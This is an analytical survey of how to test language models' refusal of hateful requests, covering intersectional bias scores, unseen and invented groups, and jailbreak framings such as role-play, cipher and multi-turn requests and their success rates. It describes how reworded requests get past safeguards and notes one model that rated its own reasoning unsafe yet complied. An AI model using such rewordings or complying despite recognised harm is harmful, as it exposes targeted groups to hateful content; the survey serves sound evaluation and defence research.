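The closest evidence for recent models concerns decisions about people. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gives each model a net bias score, in percentage points, for every combination of gender and race. Its figures include all four cells needed for an interaction. For Gemini 3 Flash, the scores are +9.4 for white men, −4.2 for Black men, −3.4 for white women and +13.4 for Black women, so the interaction is

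13.4 − (−4.2) − (−3.4) + 9.4 = 30.4 points.

The separate scores for "Black" and "woman" don't predict the score for Black women. The same calculation gives 6.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −9.8 for GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's small open model. Without margins of error, it's impossible to say which of these differ from zero, but 30 points is large enough to justify a proper test. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) also changes race and gender together and records how often a second attribute worsens or masks a bias, but it tests selection and conversation tasks rather than refusal.

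A refusal test on a current model also has to account for very high refusal rates. Suppose a model refuses 99% of attacks on people in neither group, in group A only and in group B only, but 96% of attacks on people in both. Attacks on the combination then succeed four times as often, although the interaction is only −0.03 on the probability scale. Rates close to 100% vary little by chance, so detecting this interaction takes roughly 600 prompts per cell, far fewer than the 2,800 in the earlier example. With 600 prompts per cell, the tester can expect about 6 failures in each of the first three cells and 24 in the last, and can read them all.

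## Testing refusal for groups absent from training

A tester can predict how often a model will refuse attacks on Muslim women from its refusal rates for three related targets. This method doesn't work for a group that the refusal examples never mention, because the model has learned no separate contribution to refusal for that group. If the Druze are such a group and the model still refuses to demean them, it may be responding to what the request asks for, to a resemblance between the Druze and groups in the examples, or to something it learned about the Druze in pretraining. How well a test can distinguish these explanations depends on what the tester leaves out of training.

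### What "unseen" can mean

| What training leaves out | Example | What a high refusal rate would show | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, from refusal training only | The Druze, with other religions kept in | The model does not need refusal examples for every group | Whether it relies on the group's resemblance to other religions |
| A whole attribute, from refusal training only | All disabilities | Refusal extends beyond closely related groups | Whether pretraining supplied the connection |
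| A group, from pretraining as well | An invented people | The model can work from the request alone | Whether it would recognize hatred that depends on a real group's history |

To leave a group out of training, the tester has to remove its name, alternative names, slurs, descriptions and combined identities, since training on attacks on Druze women also exposes the model to attacks on the Druze. Removing a whole attribute is even harder because attributes overlap. Hatred of Jews can be religious or racial, so a training set that excludes religion but includes ethnicity may still contain plenty of antisemitism.

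The refusal rate for the omitted group also needs two others beside it: the rate before refusal training, and the rate after the same training with the group included. The share of the training effect that carries over is then

(r_omitted − r_before) ÷ (r_included − r_before).

If a model refuses 20% of prompts attacking the Druze before training, 80% after training that includes them and 65% after training that omits them, then 75% of the increase in refusals (45 of 60 percentage points) carried over to the omitted group. Both training sets should be the same size, because a difference in size could also explain the gap in refusal rates. The harmless prompts used to check for unnecessary refusals should also name the omitted group.

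Outsiders can't do any of this with a finished commercial model. They can train an open model themselves, or compare refusal rates between groups and guess which groups the developer included few or no examples of in training.

### Invented groups

Only an invented group is certain to be missing from pretraining, and nobody seems to have published a refusal test that uses one.

*Minimal-group* experiments in social psychology randomly assign people to groups with meaningless labels, such as Group A and Group B, and then ask them to divide resources. People often favour their own group anyway. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) applies this approach to agents built on language models. It measures whom the agents favour, not whether they would refuse to attack a group, but refusal prompts could use the same kind of label.

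The closest existing test of refusal is an older one, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It includes 25 questions that apply real forms of discrimination to things that cannot suffer it, such as why white grapes should not have children. With Meta's original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 60% of these, but only 16% of another 25 questions that asked something absurd about real groups, such as why gay people can't travel through time. Without Meta's instructions, the rates were 28% and 4%. A model that relied only on a list of group names would have shown the opposite pattern. The wording of discrimination was evidently enough to trigger refusal in Llama 2, even with no group to protect. GPT-4 fully refused none of the 50 questions.

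Refusing to insult grapes is a mistake, however, so a proper test would use an invented group of people. Suppose a prompt describes the Oravesh as a small religious community in a mountain region and asks for a text calling them dirty. If the model refuses but will criticize a brand of shoes called Oravesh, it is probably responding to the attack on people. Compliance would be harder to interpret, because the model may be treating the Oravesh as fictional, and insulting an imaginary people is normal in a fantasy novel. The tester should therefore send the same request about an obscure real community, described in the same words. A much higher refusal rate for the real community would suggest that refusal depends on knowledge from pretraining, or on whether the model treats the group as real people who could be hurt.

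### Gaps between groups in 14 models

The largest comparison of real groups is *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026). It tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 with 43,961 harmful prompts in English and Portuguese about 16 groups. The researchers took about 2,000 hateful statements about each group in each language, and a language model rewrote each statement as a disguised request in one of four framings. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, counting an answer as harmful if it contained the requested content, even with a disclaimer. The vote matched human judgement on 90.5% of a sample of 2,112 answers.

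The average defence rate, meaning the share of disguised prompts that produced no harmful content, was only 25% in English. Compared with each model's own average, the rate was 12 points higher for Black targets, 7 points higher for LGBTQ+ targets and 5 points higher for Muslims. It was 3 points lower for women, 6 points lower for Chinese people and 8 points lower for people with mental or physical disabilities. GPT-4o mini had the widest gap, defending against about 54% of attacks on Black people but only 12% of those on people with mental disabilities. The order of the groups varied somewhat between models, and three of the four Llama models did worst on attacks on Chinese people.

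Brito and colleagues conclude that models memorize safeguards for particular groups instead of learning a general notion of harm. Their main example compares Mexican and Chinese targets. The average defence rate was about 27% for Mexicans and 19% for Chinese people, and in Llama 3.3 70B the rates were 52% and 33%. Both groups often face xenophobia, so a model that had learned to reject xenophobia should protect both.

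This comparison is weaker than it seems because the hateful statements were not matched across groups. The attacks shared only their framings and range of fictional settings, although Brito and colleagues describe them as identical. The statements came from collections of texts about each group, and some are much milder than others. One of the paper's examples, about Asians, combines a mild insult with a compliment. If the statements about Chinese people were subtler on average than those about Mexicans, even a model that generalized harm avoidance perfectly across groups would miss more of them. A matched test would put both groups' names into the same statements, as Khorramrouz and Levy did with their templates.

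The Portuguese results make it less likely that the choice of statements explains all the differences between groups. Those statements came from a different dataset, but Black and LGBTQ+ targets were again above average and disabled people below it. The gaps were smaller, at 5 points above average for Black targets and 4 below for disabled people. Women moved from 3 points below average to slightly above it. Mexicans were also the best-protected nationality in Khorramrouz and Levy's matched prompts. At least some of the differences therefore seem to be real.

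Chance is unlikely to explain the large gaps. When Brito and colleagues resampled the prompts 1,000 times, the margins of error were about two points. They also report that no group crossed the average in any model, but this can't be true of every resample, because 31% of their English margins include zero. The small differences in the middle of the ranking are best ignored.

Comparing refusal with detection gives better evidence that safeguards are tied to particular groups. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested how well eight models recognize hate speech, including several of the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models that Brito and colleagues used. Each model was worst at separating hateful from harmless texts when the texts were about either women or Black people. But when asked to write hateful content, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B protected Black people better than any other group. Their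 refusals therefore depend on more than their ability to recognize hatred. Something else must strengthen their refusals for this group, very possibly a large number of refusal examples about Black people. The comparison is rough, since texts about some groups may be harder for anyone to classify, and the four lowest-scoring groups in the detection test were within 0.02 of one another.

### Does the gap grow with model size?

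Brito and colleagues report that larger models treat groups less equally. They measure disparity as the standard deviation of a model's defence rates across the 13 English groups. This disparity rises with model size within each of the three open model families, and they call scaling a "bias magnifier".

Part of this rise is arithmetic. A model that defends almost nobody has no room for a gap. If belonging to a group multiplies the odds of a defence by a fixed factor, the disparity is roughly proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the model's average defence rate. For Qwen 3, r rose from 2% in the smallest model to 16% in the largest. That alone would multiply the disparity by

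(0.16 × 0.84) ÷ (0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 6.9,

even if the larger model distinguished between groups no more sharply than the smaller one. The table applies the same calculation to all three families. (The disparity for the largest Llama model comes from its published group rates.)

| Family | Defence rate, smallest to largest model | Disparity, smallest to largest model | Growth expected from arithmetic | Measured growth |
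|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (1.7B to 32B) | 2% to 16% | 0.004 to 0.062 | 6.9 times | 15.5 times |
| Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) | 7% to 24% | 0.025 to 0.095 | 2.8 times | 3.8 times |
| Llama 3 (1B to 70B) | 36% to 47% | 0.059 to 0.10 | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |

Arithmetic accounts for much of the growth in disparity in Qwen and most of it in Gemma, though some growth remains in every family. Brito and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest models look fair mainly because they are vulnerable to attacks on everyone, but they don't adjust for this. The Qwen figure is the least reliable, because with 2,000 prompts per group, chance alone would give the smallest model a disparity of about 0.003. Llama gives the clearest evidence because its average rate changed little, but its smallest and largest models come from different releases (3.2 and 3.3), so their training may differ as well as their size.

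Size is a poor guide to how well a model protects people. Llama 3.2 1B had a higher defence rate than Qwen 3 32B, Gemma 3 27B or GPT-4o mini. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* attributes most differences in safety behaviour to the later stages of training, because models from the same family behave alike across sizes and generations. It also attributes uneven protection to gaps in the training data, and recommends that developers check how well their labelled examples cover each group.

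### Leaving one group out

Leaving a group out of training is a more direct test of whether models memorize safeguards for particular groups than comparing defence rates. Those rates could differ even if a model had one general notion of demeaning people, because it might apply that notion more strictly to some targets or recognize demeaning content more easily in some texts. If safeguards belong to particular groups, training on other groups should not protect the omitted one.

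Brito and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B with DPO on pairs of answers to their own prompts. In each pair, the better answer was a refusal by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the worse one was harmful content that Llama had produced. They removed every example about Native Americans from the training data, then tested the model on the roughly 2,000 prompts about Native Americans. The defence rate rose from 0.32 to 0.73.

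They also left out of training the framing, one of four, that the model had handled worst. The defence rate on that framing rose from 0.06 to 0.39, so the model still failed on most of those prompts. The gain was 33 percentage points, compared with 41 for the omitted group, but the odds of a defence rose about tenfold for the framing and less than sixfold for the group.

These results count against the claim that models can learn only group by group. Much of what Llama learned from attacks on other groups carried over to Native Americans. Brito and colleagues conclude much the same about Llama, and attribute the gaps in the other models to the usual training methods. That explanation for the gaps may be right, but they don't test it, because they don't know which groups the developers' examples covered. If GPT-4o mini's training included many attacks on disabled people, its low defence rate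 for them would need another explanation.

It is also unclear how complete the transfer was, because Brito and colleagues don't compare the 0.73 with a version of the model whose training included Native Americans. If that version had reached 0.75, about 95% of the effect would have carried over, and examples about Native Americans would seem nearly unnecessary. If it had reached 0.98, only 62% would have carried over, and those examples would still seem to matter a great deal.

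Omitting Native Americans was also a fairly easy test, because eight other groups defined by race, ethnicity, nationality or religion remained in training, including Black people, Latinos and Asians. The model could have extended its refusals to a similar group but not to disabled people, whom the larger models protected worst. Omitting both disability groups together would have tested whether refusals extend to them, since no other English group in the benchmark concerns health.

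The most serious problem is that the study has no harmless prompts, as Brito and colleagues acknowledge. DPO taught the model to prefer refusals on thousands of long prompts. The prompts about Native Americans were also long, came from the same language model as the training prompts, and used the same framings and kinds of fictional setting. The model might have learned to refuse prompts in that style, or just to refuse more often, and either would raise the defence rate for any group. It did not learn to refuse everything, since it still failed on 27% of the prompts about Native Americans and 61% of those in the omitted framing. But a general rise in refusal explains both results about as well as a better notion of harm does.

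Testing harmless requests in the same style, such as a story about a Native American scientist in one of the same settings, would help decide between these explanations. Repeating the experiment with each of the 13 English groups omitted in turn, and once more with both disability groups omitted, would take 14 training runs, which is not expensive for a model with a billion parameters. These runs would show whether the result for Native Americans was typical, which can't be determined by omitting only one group.

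### The older record in hate speech detection

Researchers working on hate speech detection studied the same question several years earlier. Their results are mainly of historical interest, because most of the models they used are now obsolete and labeling text is a different task from declining to write it. However, they tried experimental designs that nobody has yet applied to refusal.

The early tests trained a hate speech detector on one dataset and tested it on another. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) reviewed these tests in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* and found that scores often fell by about 30 points, even for models that had seemed the best available. But datasets can differ in platform, annotators and definition of hate speech as well as in the groups targeted, so these tests can't isolate the effect of an unseen group.

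Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, removed most of those differences. They built a separate collection of texts for each of ten groups. In each collection, 30% of the texts were hateful, drawn equally from the same four datasets. They then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on one group's collection at a time and tested it on the others. F1 on hateful texts was often above 70 for the group used in training and below 40 for a different group. Labelling every text as hateful would have scored about 46, so these detectors must have missed most of the attacks on unfamiliar groups.

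Detectors trained on one religion worked best on other religions, and the same was true within race and ethnicity and within gender and sexuality. They transferred worst from race or religion to gender and sexuality, and better between race and religion, possibly because people who attack Muslims or Jews often treat them as races. Whether a group was socially dominant or marginalized mattered less than its category. If refusal works the same way, Brito and colleagues' result for Native Americans is weak evidence of what would happen with disabled people.

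Yoder and colleagues put combined identities into more than one collection, so an attack on Asian women counted as an example for both Asian people and women. This overlap would make transfer look slightly better than it was. But training on a single group is a much harsher test than training on all groups but one. A detector trained on attacks on twelve groups can learn what the attacks have in common, while one trained only on attacks on women has no examples that separate the insults from their target. This difference in design could explain much of the contrast between Yoder and colleagues' pessimistic results and the large gain for Native Americans.

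*Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Risius and colleagues, 2024) left two groups at a time out of training, and in a separate dataset left out two whole attributes. Its method, GetFair, tries to filter information about the target out of the detector's representation of a text, so that the detector has to judge how the text talks about people rather than whom it mentions. A second network generates the filter from the group's name, which lets GetFair handle groups that were not in training. The table compares GetFair's accuracy with that of the best of five rival methods.

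| Left out of training | GetFair | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims and white people | 73.7% | 68.9% |
| Women and Black people | 77.8% | 71.0% |
| Religion and sexuality | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Age and disability | 70.7% | 70.6% |

GetFair had a clear advantage for omitted groups but almost none for omitted attributes. This only hints that whole attributes are harder, because the two halves of the table use different datasets. Chen and colleagues also found that transfer depended on similarity between groups. GetFair normally gives similar filters to groups whose names have similar word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words, such as word2vec's). Without this constraint, differences in error rates between groups grew about tenfold on the first dataset and nearly threefold on the second, while F1 barely changed. The method thus depends on what the embeddings already encode about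 each group's name, and an invented group's name would have no embedding.

The results for one rival method show again that small gaps in error rates between groups don't mean a method is accurate. When religion and sexuality were missing from training, it had the most equal error rates of all the methods, but its accuracy was 50.5%, about as good as guessing.

### Newer tests of detection

Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) found in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* that a model can fail on unfamiliar combinations of familiar groups and attacks. They trained Gemma 2 9B to mark threats in real posts, where certain threats tend to accompany certain targets. It scored 73.8 on similar posts but 56.6 on artificial ones that paired the same threats and targets more evenly. For example, it recognized a threat against one group but missed the same threat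 against Indigenous Australians. When they trained it on the artificial posts, it scored 76.1 on those and 73.0 on the real ones.

They then built a benchmark that includes targets missing from the training data. Some are new groups within an attribute the training data covered, such as Nepalese people and Pacific Islanders, while others involve attributes the training data lacked, such as pregnancy and veteran status. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real posts alone, scored between 46 and 47 on the whole benchmark. Replacing three-quarters of those posts with balanced artificial ones raised the scores to between 49 and 50. Both models had scored above 75 on ordinary test posts. An expert who checked a sample of the benchmark agreed with only 76% of the labels, but the label errors are too few to explain such low scores. The overall scores also cover new insults and other changes,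 so they don't isolate the effect of unseen groups.

Calabrese and colleagues warn that testers overestimate how well pretrained models generalize if they treat everything missing from the training data as unknown to the model. The same caution applies to treating Native Americans as an unknown group in Brito and colleagues' experiment.

More varied real data can also help. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 36 English datasets of hateful and abusive text together. On 14 of 17 tasks, this worked better than training on each dataset separately. The model scored 81.0 at detecting misogyny, for example, compared with 74.8 after training on the misogyny dataset alone, so examples from other sources evidently helped. But the joint training included examples from the misogyny dataset, so these scores can't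 show what the model would do with a group that no dataset mentioned.

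## Testing refusal under new framings

Unlike the tests so far, which change whom a request attacks, a framing test keeps the content and target the same and changes the form, for example from a direct question to a scene in a story. Most research on this concerns jailbreaks, which are requests reworded to get past a model's refusals, and it mostly covers crimes and weapons. It is good evidence on whether refusal survives a change of form, but weaker evidence on whether refusal of hateful requests does.

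### When a framing is really new

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) sorts framings by how they work, into eight categories and seventeen narrower mechanisms. It treats framing and harm as separate dimensions because any framing can be used with any harm. If the refusal examples already pair a framing with another harm, such as theft, using that framing to request an insult to a group therefore creates only a new combination. A framing can also be a combination in itself. If the examples include stories in English and plain requests in Portuguese, the only new thing about a story in Portuguese is the pairing. A framing is entirely new only if it has an element that appears nowhere in the examples.

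The answer also depends on how finely the tester divides framings. The same framing may count as familiar on a list of eight categories but new on a list of seventeen mechanisms. A claim that refusal carries over to "new framings" therefore means little without the list used to classify them.

### Abilities that reach further than refusal

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard explanation for failures under new framings. Pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training, so a model learns to follow requests in many forms in which it has never learned to refuse them. Wei et al. called this mismatched generalization, and distinguished it from competing objectives, where a request puts the model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to be safe. Rewordings based on these two ideas drew unsafe answers to over 96% of the harmful prompts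 they tried on GPT-4 and other models of the time.

Those models are long obsolete, but the paper's argument about scale still matters. Larger models understand more forms of request, so scale alone won't close the gap and may widen it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Mismatched generalization can easily become a circular explanation. Outsiders rarely know which framings a commercial model's refusal training covered, so they may infer from a failure that the framing was missing from training, and then use that inference to explain the failure.

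### The same meaning in another structure

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, avoid this difficulty by comparing requests that have the same meaning. Under their standard, a model that responds safely to a request in one structure must also respond safely to it in any other, such as several messages instead of one, images instead of text, or another language. Like the comparison in Frappied, this changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. (Like the floor and parity criteria, this standard needs a minimum refusal rate.)

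The models tested were from 2024 or earlier. On average, harmful requests succeeded 21.0% of the time in a single message and 24.1% when spread over several. The two formats differed much more on individual requests. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful requests worked only over several messages, 8.3% worked only in a single message, and half worked both ways. Some of this is chance, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that nearly one in five of its prompts received both the lowest and the highest possible score over ten tries. But chance alone should produce about as many requests that work only in a single message as requests that work only over several, and for Claude 3 Opus the second kind was five times as common.

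Structures also interact. For a preview version of GPT-4, spreading a request over several messages reduced the success rate from 58% to 4% when the request called for an answer in Welsh, but raised it slightly, from 42% to 48%, when the request called for an answer in code.

Some low rates of harmful responses reflect poor comprehension rather than safety. In tests by Broomfield and colleagues, models properly understood only 2.83% of instructions presented as images in less common languages, compared with 44.82% of instructions presented as text in the same languages. Maple and colleagues similarly warn that a model may respond harmlessly because it can't interpret the request. Sending a harmless request in the same framing shows whether the model can understand requests presented that way.

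The most informative result comes from a defence in which GPT-4o first restated each request in plain English. It answered the original only if a separate check showed that it would not refuse the restatement. On the two structures that had worked best against it, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 44% to 6%. Since GPT-4o did both the restating and the refusing, it must already have been able to recognize most of these requests as harmful once they were in plain form. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%, but there were only 90 such requests in each structure, so the rise could be due to chance.

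### Are new framings mostly recombinations?

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (ICLR 2026), Dabas, Huynh and colleagues propose that new jailbreaks largely recombine elements of earlier ones. They analysed 32 attack papers published over two years, using an automated process to extract each attack's "skills" and compress them into a smaller dictionary of basic elements. Language models wrote readable descriptions of these elements. The researchers then tried to express unseen attacks as combinations of a few earlier elements. This worked well, and results improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

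They used this finding to develop Adversarial Skill Compositional Training, which trains a model on many different combinations of elements instead of on separate known attacks. This made models substantially more robust to attacks absent from training, including attacks spread over several messages, while over-refusal stayed low. Covering more elements helped, as did adding examples. Variety also mattered in Uselis and colleagues' experiments with images, where it mattered more than quantity.

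If the hypothesis is right, most framings that look new are new combinations of earlier elements, and a developer can prepare for them. But the steady rise in explanatory power is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding elements to a dictionary can hardly make the best available description worse, so some improvement would appear even if later attacks had little to do with earlier ones. A better test is whether elements from earlier attacks describe later ones more accurately than an equally large set of unrelated elements. The 32 papers also come from researchers who read and build on each other's work, so recombination may reflect their habits more than the range of possible framings. Even if the hypothesis is right, new attacks are only "largely" recombinations, and it is unclear what the rest consists of and how much damage it could do.

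The hypothesis also applies to attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that framings which fail separately can succeed together. Training on separate attacks was not enough, but training on combinations worked. This suggests that models need examples of how framings combine, as the strict definition of compositional generalization requires.

A dictionary of framings written in human terms may not match how a model represents them, and two framings that a person would list separately may be nearly the same to the model. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) recorded internal activity as models began to answer and found the main directions in which it varied. Along these directions, families of jailbreaks that read quite differently overlapped substantially. Choosing training examples to cover these directions,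 rather than to vary the wording, made a model robust with fewer examples.

The results in *AttentionSwitch* (2026) are hard to reconcile with the emphasis on coverage. The paper describes a defence that learns which attention heads (the model components that pass information between words) to strengthen or weaken. Trained on plain harmful requests alone, the defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding two kinds of jailbreak to its training raised this only to 96.58%, with over-refusal at about 10% either way. Perhaps a method that only adjusts existing components relies on what the model has already learned, and so needs fewer examples in each framing.

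### Why plain refusals fail to carry over

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary refusal training with their method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same plainly worded harmful instructions and tested them on four other framings. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers.

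| Framing | 8B, plain refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, plain refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Role-play | 45.5 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| Cipher-style | 58 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Historical | 50 | 17 | 40 | 19 |
| Persuasive | 92 | 44 | 72 | 38 |

More training of the same kind did not help much. When the researchers increased the harmful examples from 800 to 5,000, the smaller model's rate of unsafe answers to plain requests fell from 7.5% to 3.5%. But the rate rose from 31.5% to 45.5% for role-play requests, and by eight percentage points each for cipher-style and persuasive requests. Among the new framings, it fell only for the historical one. The larger set also contained twelve times as many helpful examples, which may have made the model more compliant, so the extra refusal examples did not necessarily cause the increases.

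Wang and colleagues explain the failures with a standard result from the theory of learning, which in simplified form is

error on new framings ≤ error on training framings + distance between the two + λ.

The distance is measured in the model's own representations, and λ is an error that no model of the same type can avoid. Adding plain examples mainly reduces the first term. In the refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests were clearly separated from harmless ones, but many reframed requests lay among the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues argue that a stock refusal is so easy to learn that the model relies on superficial features of the prompt. Kim and Kim make a similar argument about over-refusal.

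They also argue that the refusal-trained model already has the knowledge it needs. When they sampled 64 answers to each role-play request and counted a failure only if none was safe, the smaller model's failure rate fell from 45.5% to 5%. This is weak evidence, because a model that refused 5% of requests at random would refuse at least once in 64 tries about 96% of the time. Sampling 64 answers to each of a set of harmless requests in the same framings would show whether the occasional refusals are related to harm.

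Safety Reasoning with Guidelines replaces the stock refusals. GPT-4o writes step-by-step reasoning that follows written guidelines, which tell it to consider several lines of thought, review its own steps and rate their safety. A filter keeps only examples that follow the guidelines and end in a refusal. The model then trains on the reasoning without seeing the guidelines, so it has to internalize them. Wang and colleagues report that this reduced unsafe answers under new framings by an average of 46.3 points in the smaller model and 54.8 in the larger one. (The rates in the table give about a point less.)

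Different framings needed different parts of the method. In a smaller experiment, reasoning alone cut unsafe answers to cipher-style requests from 50% to 2.5%, but barely changed the rate for role-play, which went from 31.5% to 30%. Adding self-review lowered the role-play rate to 11%, and also requiring the final answer to follow from the model's own safety rating lowered it to 4.5%. Without that requirement, the model sometimes gave its reasoning the worst possible safety rating and then complied with the request anyway.

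The method remained weak against persuasive requests, where two rival methods that act on a model's internal representations did much better. When another language model kept rewriting the requests, the method also failed on 68% of them in the smaller model and 58% in the larger one. After examining these failures, the researchers added a guideline that reduced the rates to 14% and 4%. This shows how quickly a developer can update the guidelines, but by then the framing was no longer unseen. The helpfulness tests covered coding, mathematics and tool use, so they would not show whether the model had begun refusing harmless role-play.

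### Harmful aims that the request never states

A request can also leave its harmful aim unstated. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, using aims that a model must infer from scattered parts of a text. Two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model responded safely 100% of the time when the aim was explicit. When they had to infer it, 18% of one model's answers and 45% of the other's were unsafe, compared with about 66% without the safety tuning. The tuning also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%. Together, these errors suggest that the two models relied heavily on surface signs of harm.

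Larger models had the same problem. Across 15 of them, with the longest texts, 95% of answers were safe when the aim was explicit and 42% when the models had to infer it. GPT-5.2, one of the newest models tested, averaged 78% safe answers on inferred aims, and later models may do better. Misunderstanding was not the main cause of the failures. With the longest texts, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B worked out comparable harmless aims at least 95% of the time, but responded safely to only 40–53% of the harmful ones. More reasoning helped the larger GPT-OSS-120B, whose share of safe answers rose from 12% at low effort to 63% at high effort. Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it got the highest harm score, so these figures probably understate the problem.

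### How to hold out a framing fairly

To hold out a framing, a tester has to remove every version of it from training, however it is worded. *DARWIN* (2026) does this well. It groups framings into families by how they work and keeps whole families out of training. It also keeps out the harmful requests used in the test, since a model might otherwise refuse a reframed request only because it had seen the plain version. The test uses 30 strategies and 100 requests. "Unseen" still means only that the experiment left a family out, since the developer of the original model may have trained on it.

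The requests need variety too. In *Beyond AUROC*, a study of jailbreak detectors, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that one published set of attack prompts repeated a single underlying request. They rebuilt it with 850 different ones. Even varied prompts are not independent if they share a template, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out. The effective number of prompts is roughly

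n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total, m is the number per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same template. With 30 framings, 100 prompts in each and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 prompts are worth about 275 independent ones. A test with a single held-out framing is still a sample of one framing, however many prompts it has. This is a further limit on Brito and colleagues' result for one omitted framing, where the defence rate rose from 0.06 to 0.39.

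The remedy is to hold out each family in turn. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this for four families of attack with a different aim, extracting a system's hidden instructions. It also uses separate harmless prompts for training and testing. Its detector caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks with no false alarms. Scores this high on every family are impressive, but they could also mean that the families share some obvious feature, so that none was really new to the detector. Comparing the families inside the model, as Kang and colleagues did, would help to show whether they do.

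Tests should also include harmless prompts in the held-out framing, because a model can pass by refusing every prompt in that framing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, refused 69.44% of the harmless requests that Broomfield and colleagues presented in unusual structures. The harmless prompts should also resemble what real users send. When Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts, it flagged 12–27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. They also found that improving a detector's coverage of one family of prompts could reduce its coverage of others, so a developer who fixes one framing should retest the rest.

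### Why framing and target must be crossed

Reframing a request raises the risk of an unsafe answer more for some harms than for others. Maple and colleagues sent eight open models 24 requests in each of 11 categories of harm, first plainly and then reframed. Unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime, but only from 17.71% to 21.79% for hate. Reframing therefore multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by 12.6 for violent crime and by 1.3 for hate. A tester who applied the violent crime multiplier to hate would predict unsafe answers to 73% of the reframed hate requests, more than three times the measured rate.

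The factor of 12.6 is imprecise because it depends on 3 unsafe answers out of 192. If the true rate of unsafe answers were about 4.5%, the upper end of the margin of error, the factor would still be around 4. The automatic judge's errors are a more serious concern. In a check against human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The second rate can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the judge would then have labelled at least 37.9% of all answers unsafe, and it labelled only 18.65% of answers to reframed requests unsafe. Its accuracy must therefore vary a lot with the kind of answer, and it may vary between harms too.

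The published results average each harm over all framings and each framing over all harms. Role-play and templates produced the most unsafe answers overall, at 35.7%, but these averages don't show whether role-play and templates are also the most effective at eliciting hateful answers, let alone hatred of a particular group.

Testing framing and target separately can miss a serious failure even if the two do not interact. Suppose a model refuses 98% of requests for plain attacks on Muslims, 90% for plain attacks on the Druze and 90% for attacks on Muslims written as stories. Changing only the target or only the framing would therefore show a refusal rate of 90%. For attacks on the Druze written as stories, the additive rule predicts odds of 9 × 9 ÷ 49, or about 1.65, which is a refusal rate of 62%. The true rate could be even lower if the model relies on familiar names when the form is unfamiliar.

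A complete test therefore needs all four of these cells, with harmless controls in each.

| Framing | Target | What the cell tests |
|---|---|---|
| In training | In training, but never with this framing | A new combination of known parts |
| Held out | In training | A new framing |
| In training | Held out | An unseen group |
| Held out | Held out | Both at once |

Brito and colleagues' prompts could supply much of this. Their English prompts already pair each of 13 groups with each of four framings. If the framings are evenly spread, each pairing has about 500 prompts, which would give a margin of error of about four percentage points. The researchers left out Native Americans in one training run and one framing in another. A third run that left out both would test the remaining case, an unseen group under an unseen framing.

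## Telling recognition of harm from reaction to a group's name

If a model refuses 90% of attacks on an unseen group such as the Druze, it may have recognized the harm in the requests, or it may have reacted to the word "Druze", as it might to the name of any religious minority. Every attack contains both the harm and the name, so attacks alone can't show which explanation is right. Adding benign controls, which keep the name but drop the harm, can separate the two.

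Suppose two models each refuse 90% of harmful prompts about the Druze. Model A refuses 5% of harmless prompts that name them, and model B refuses 60%. With 200 harmless prompts, the margins of error are 3 and 7 points, so chance can't explain the difference. Model B would often decline to help a Druze user with a family history or a wedding speech. Its 90% refusal rate on harmful prompts is also much weaker evidence than model A's that it recognizes harm, since it refuses most prompts about the Druze whether or not they are harmful.

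Model B's 60% refusal rate doesn't prove that the group's name causes the refusals, because the model might refuse 60% of all harmless prompts. A full test therefore also includes prompts that name no group. The table gives invented results for all four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, names the Druze | 90% | 90% |
| Harmful, names no group | 78% | 11% |
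| Harmless, names the Druze | 5% | 60% |
| Harmless, names no group | 2% | 2% |

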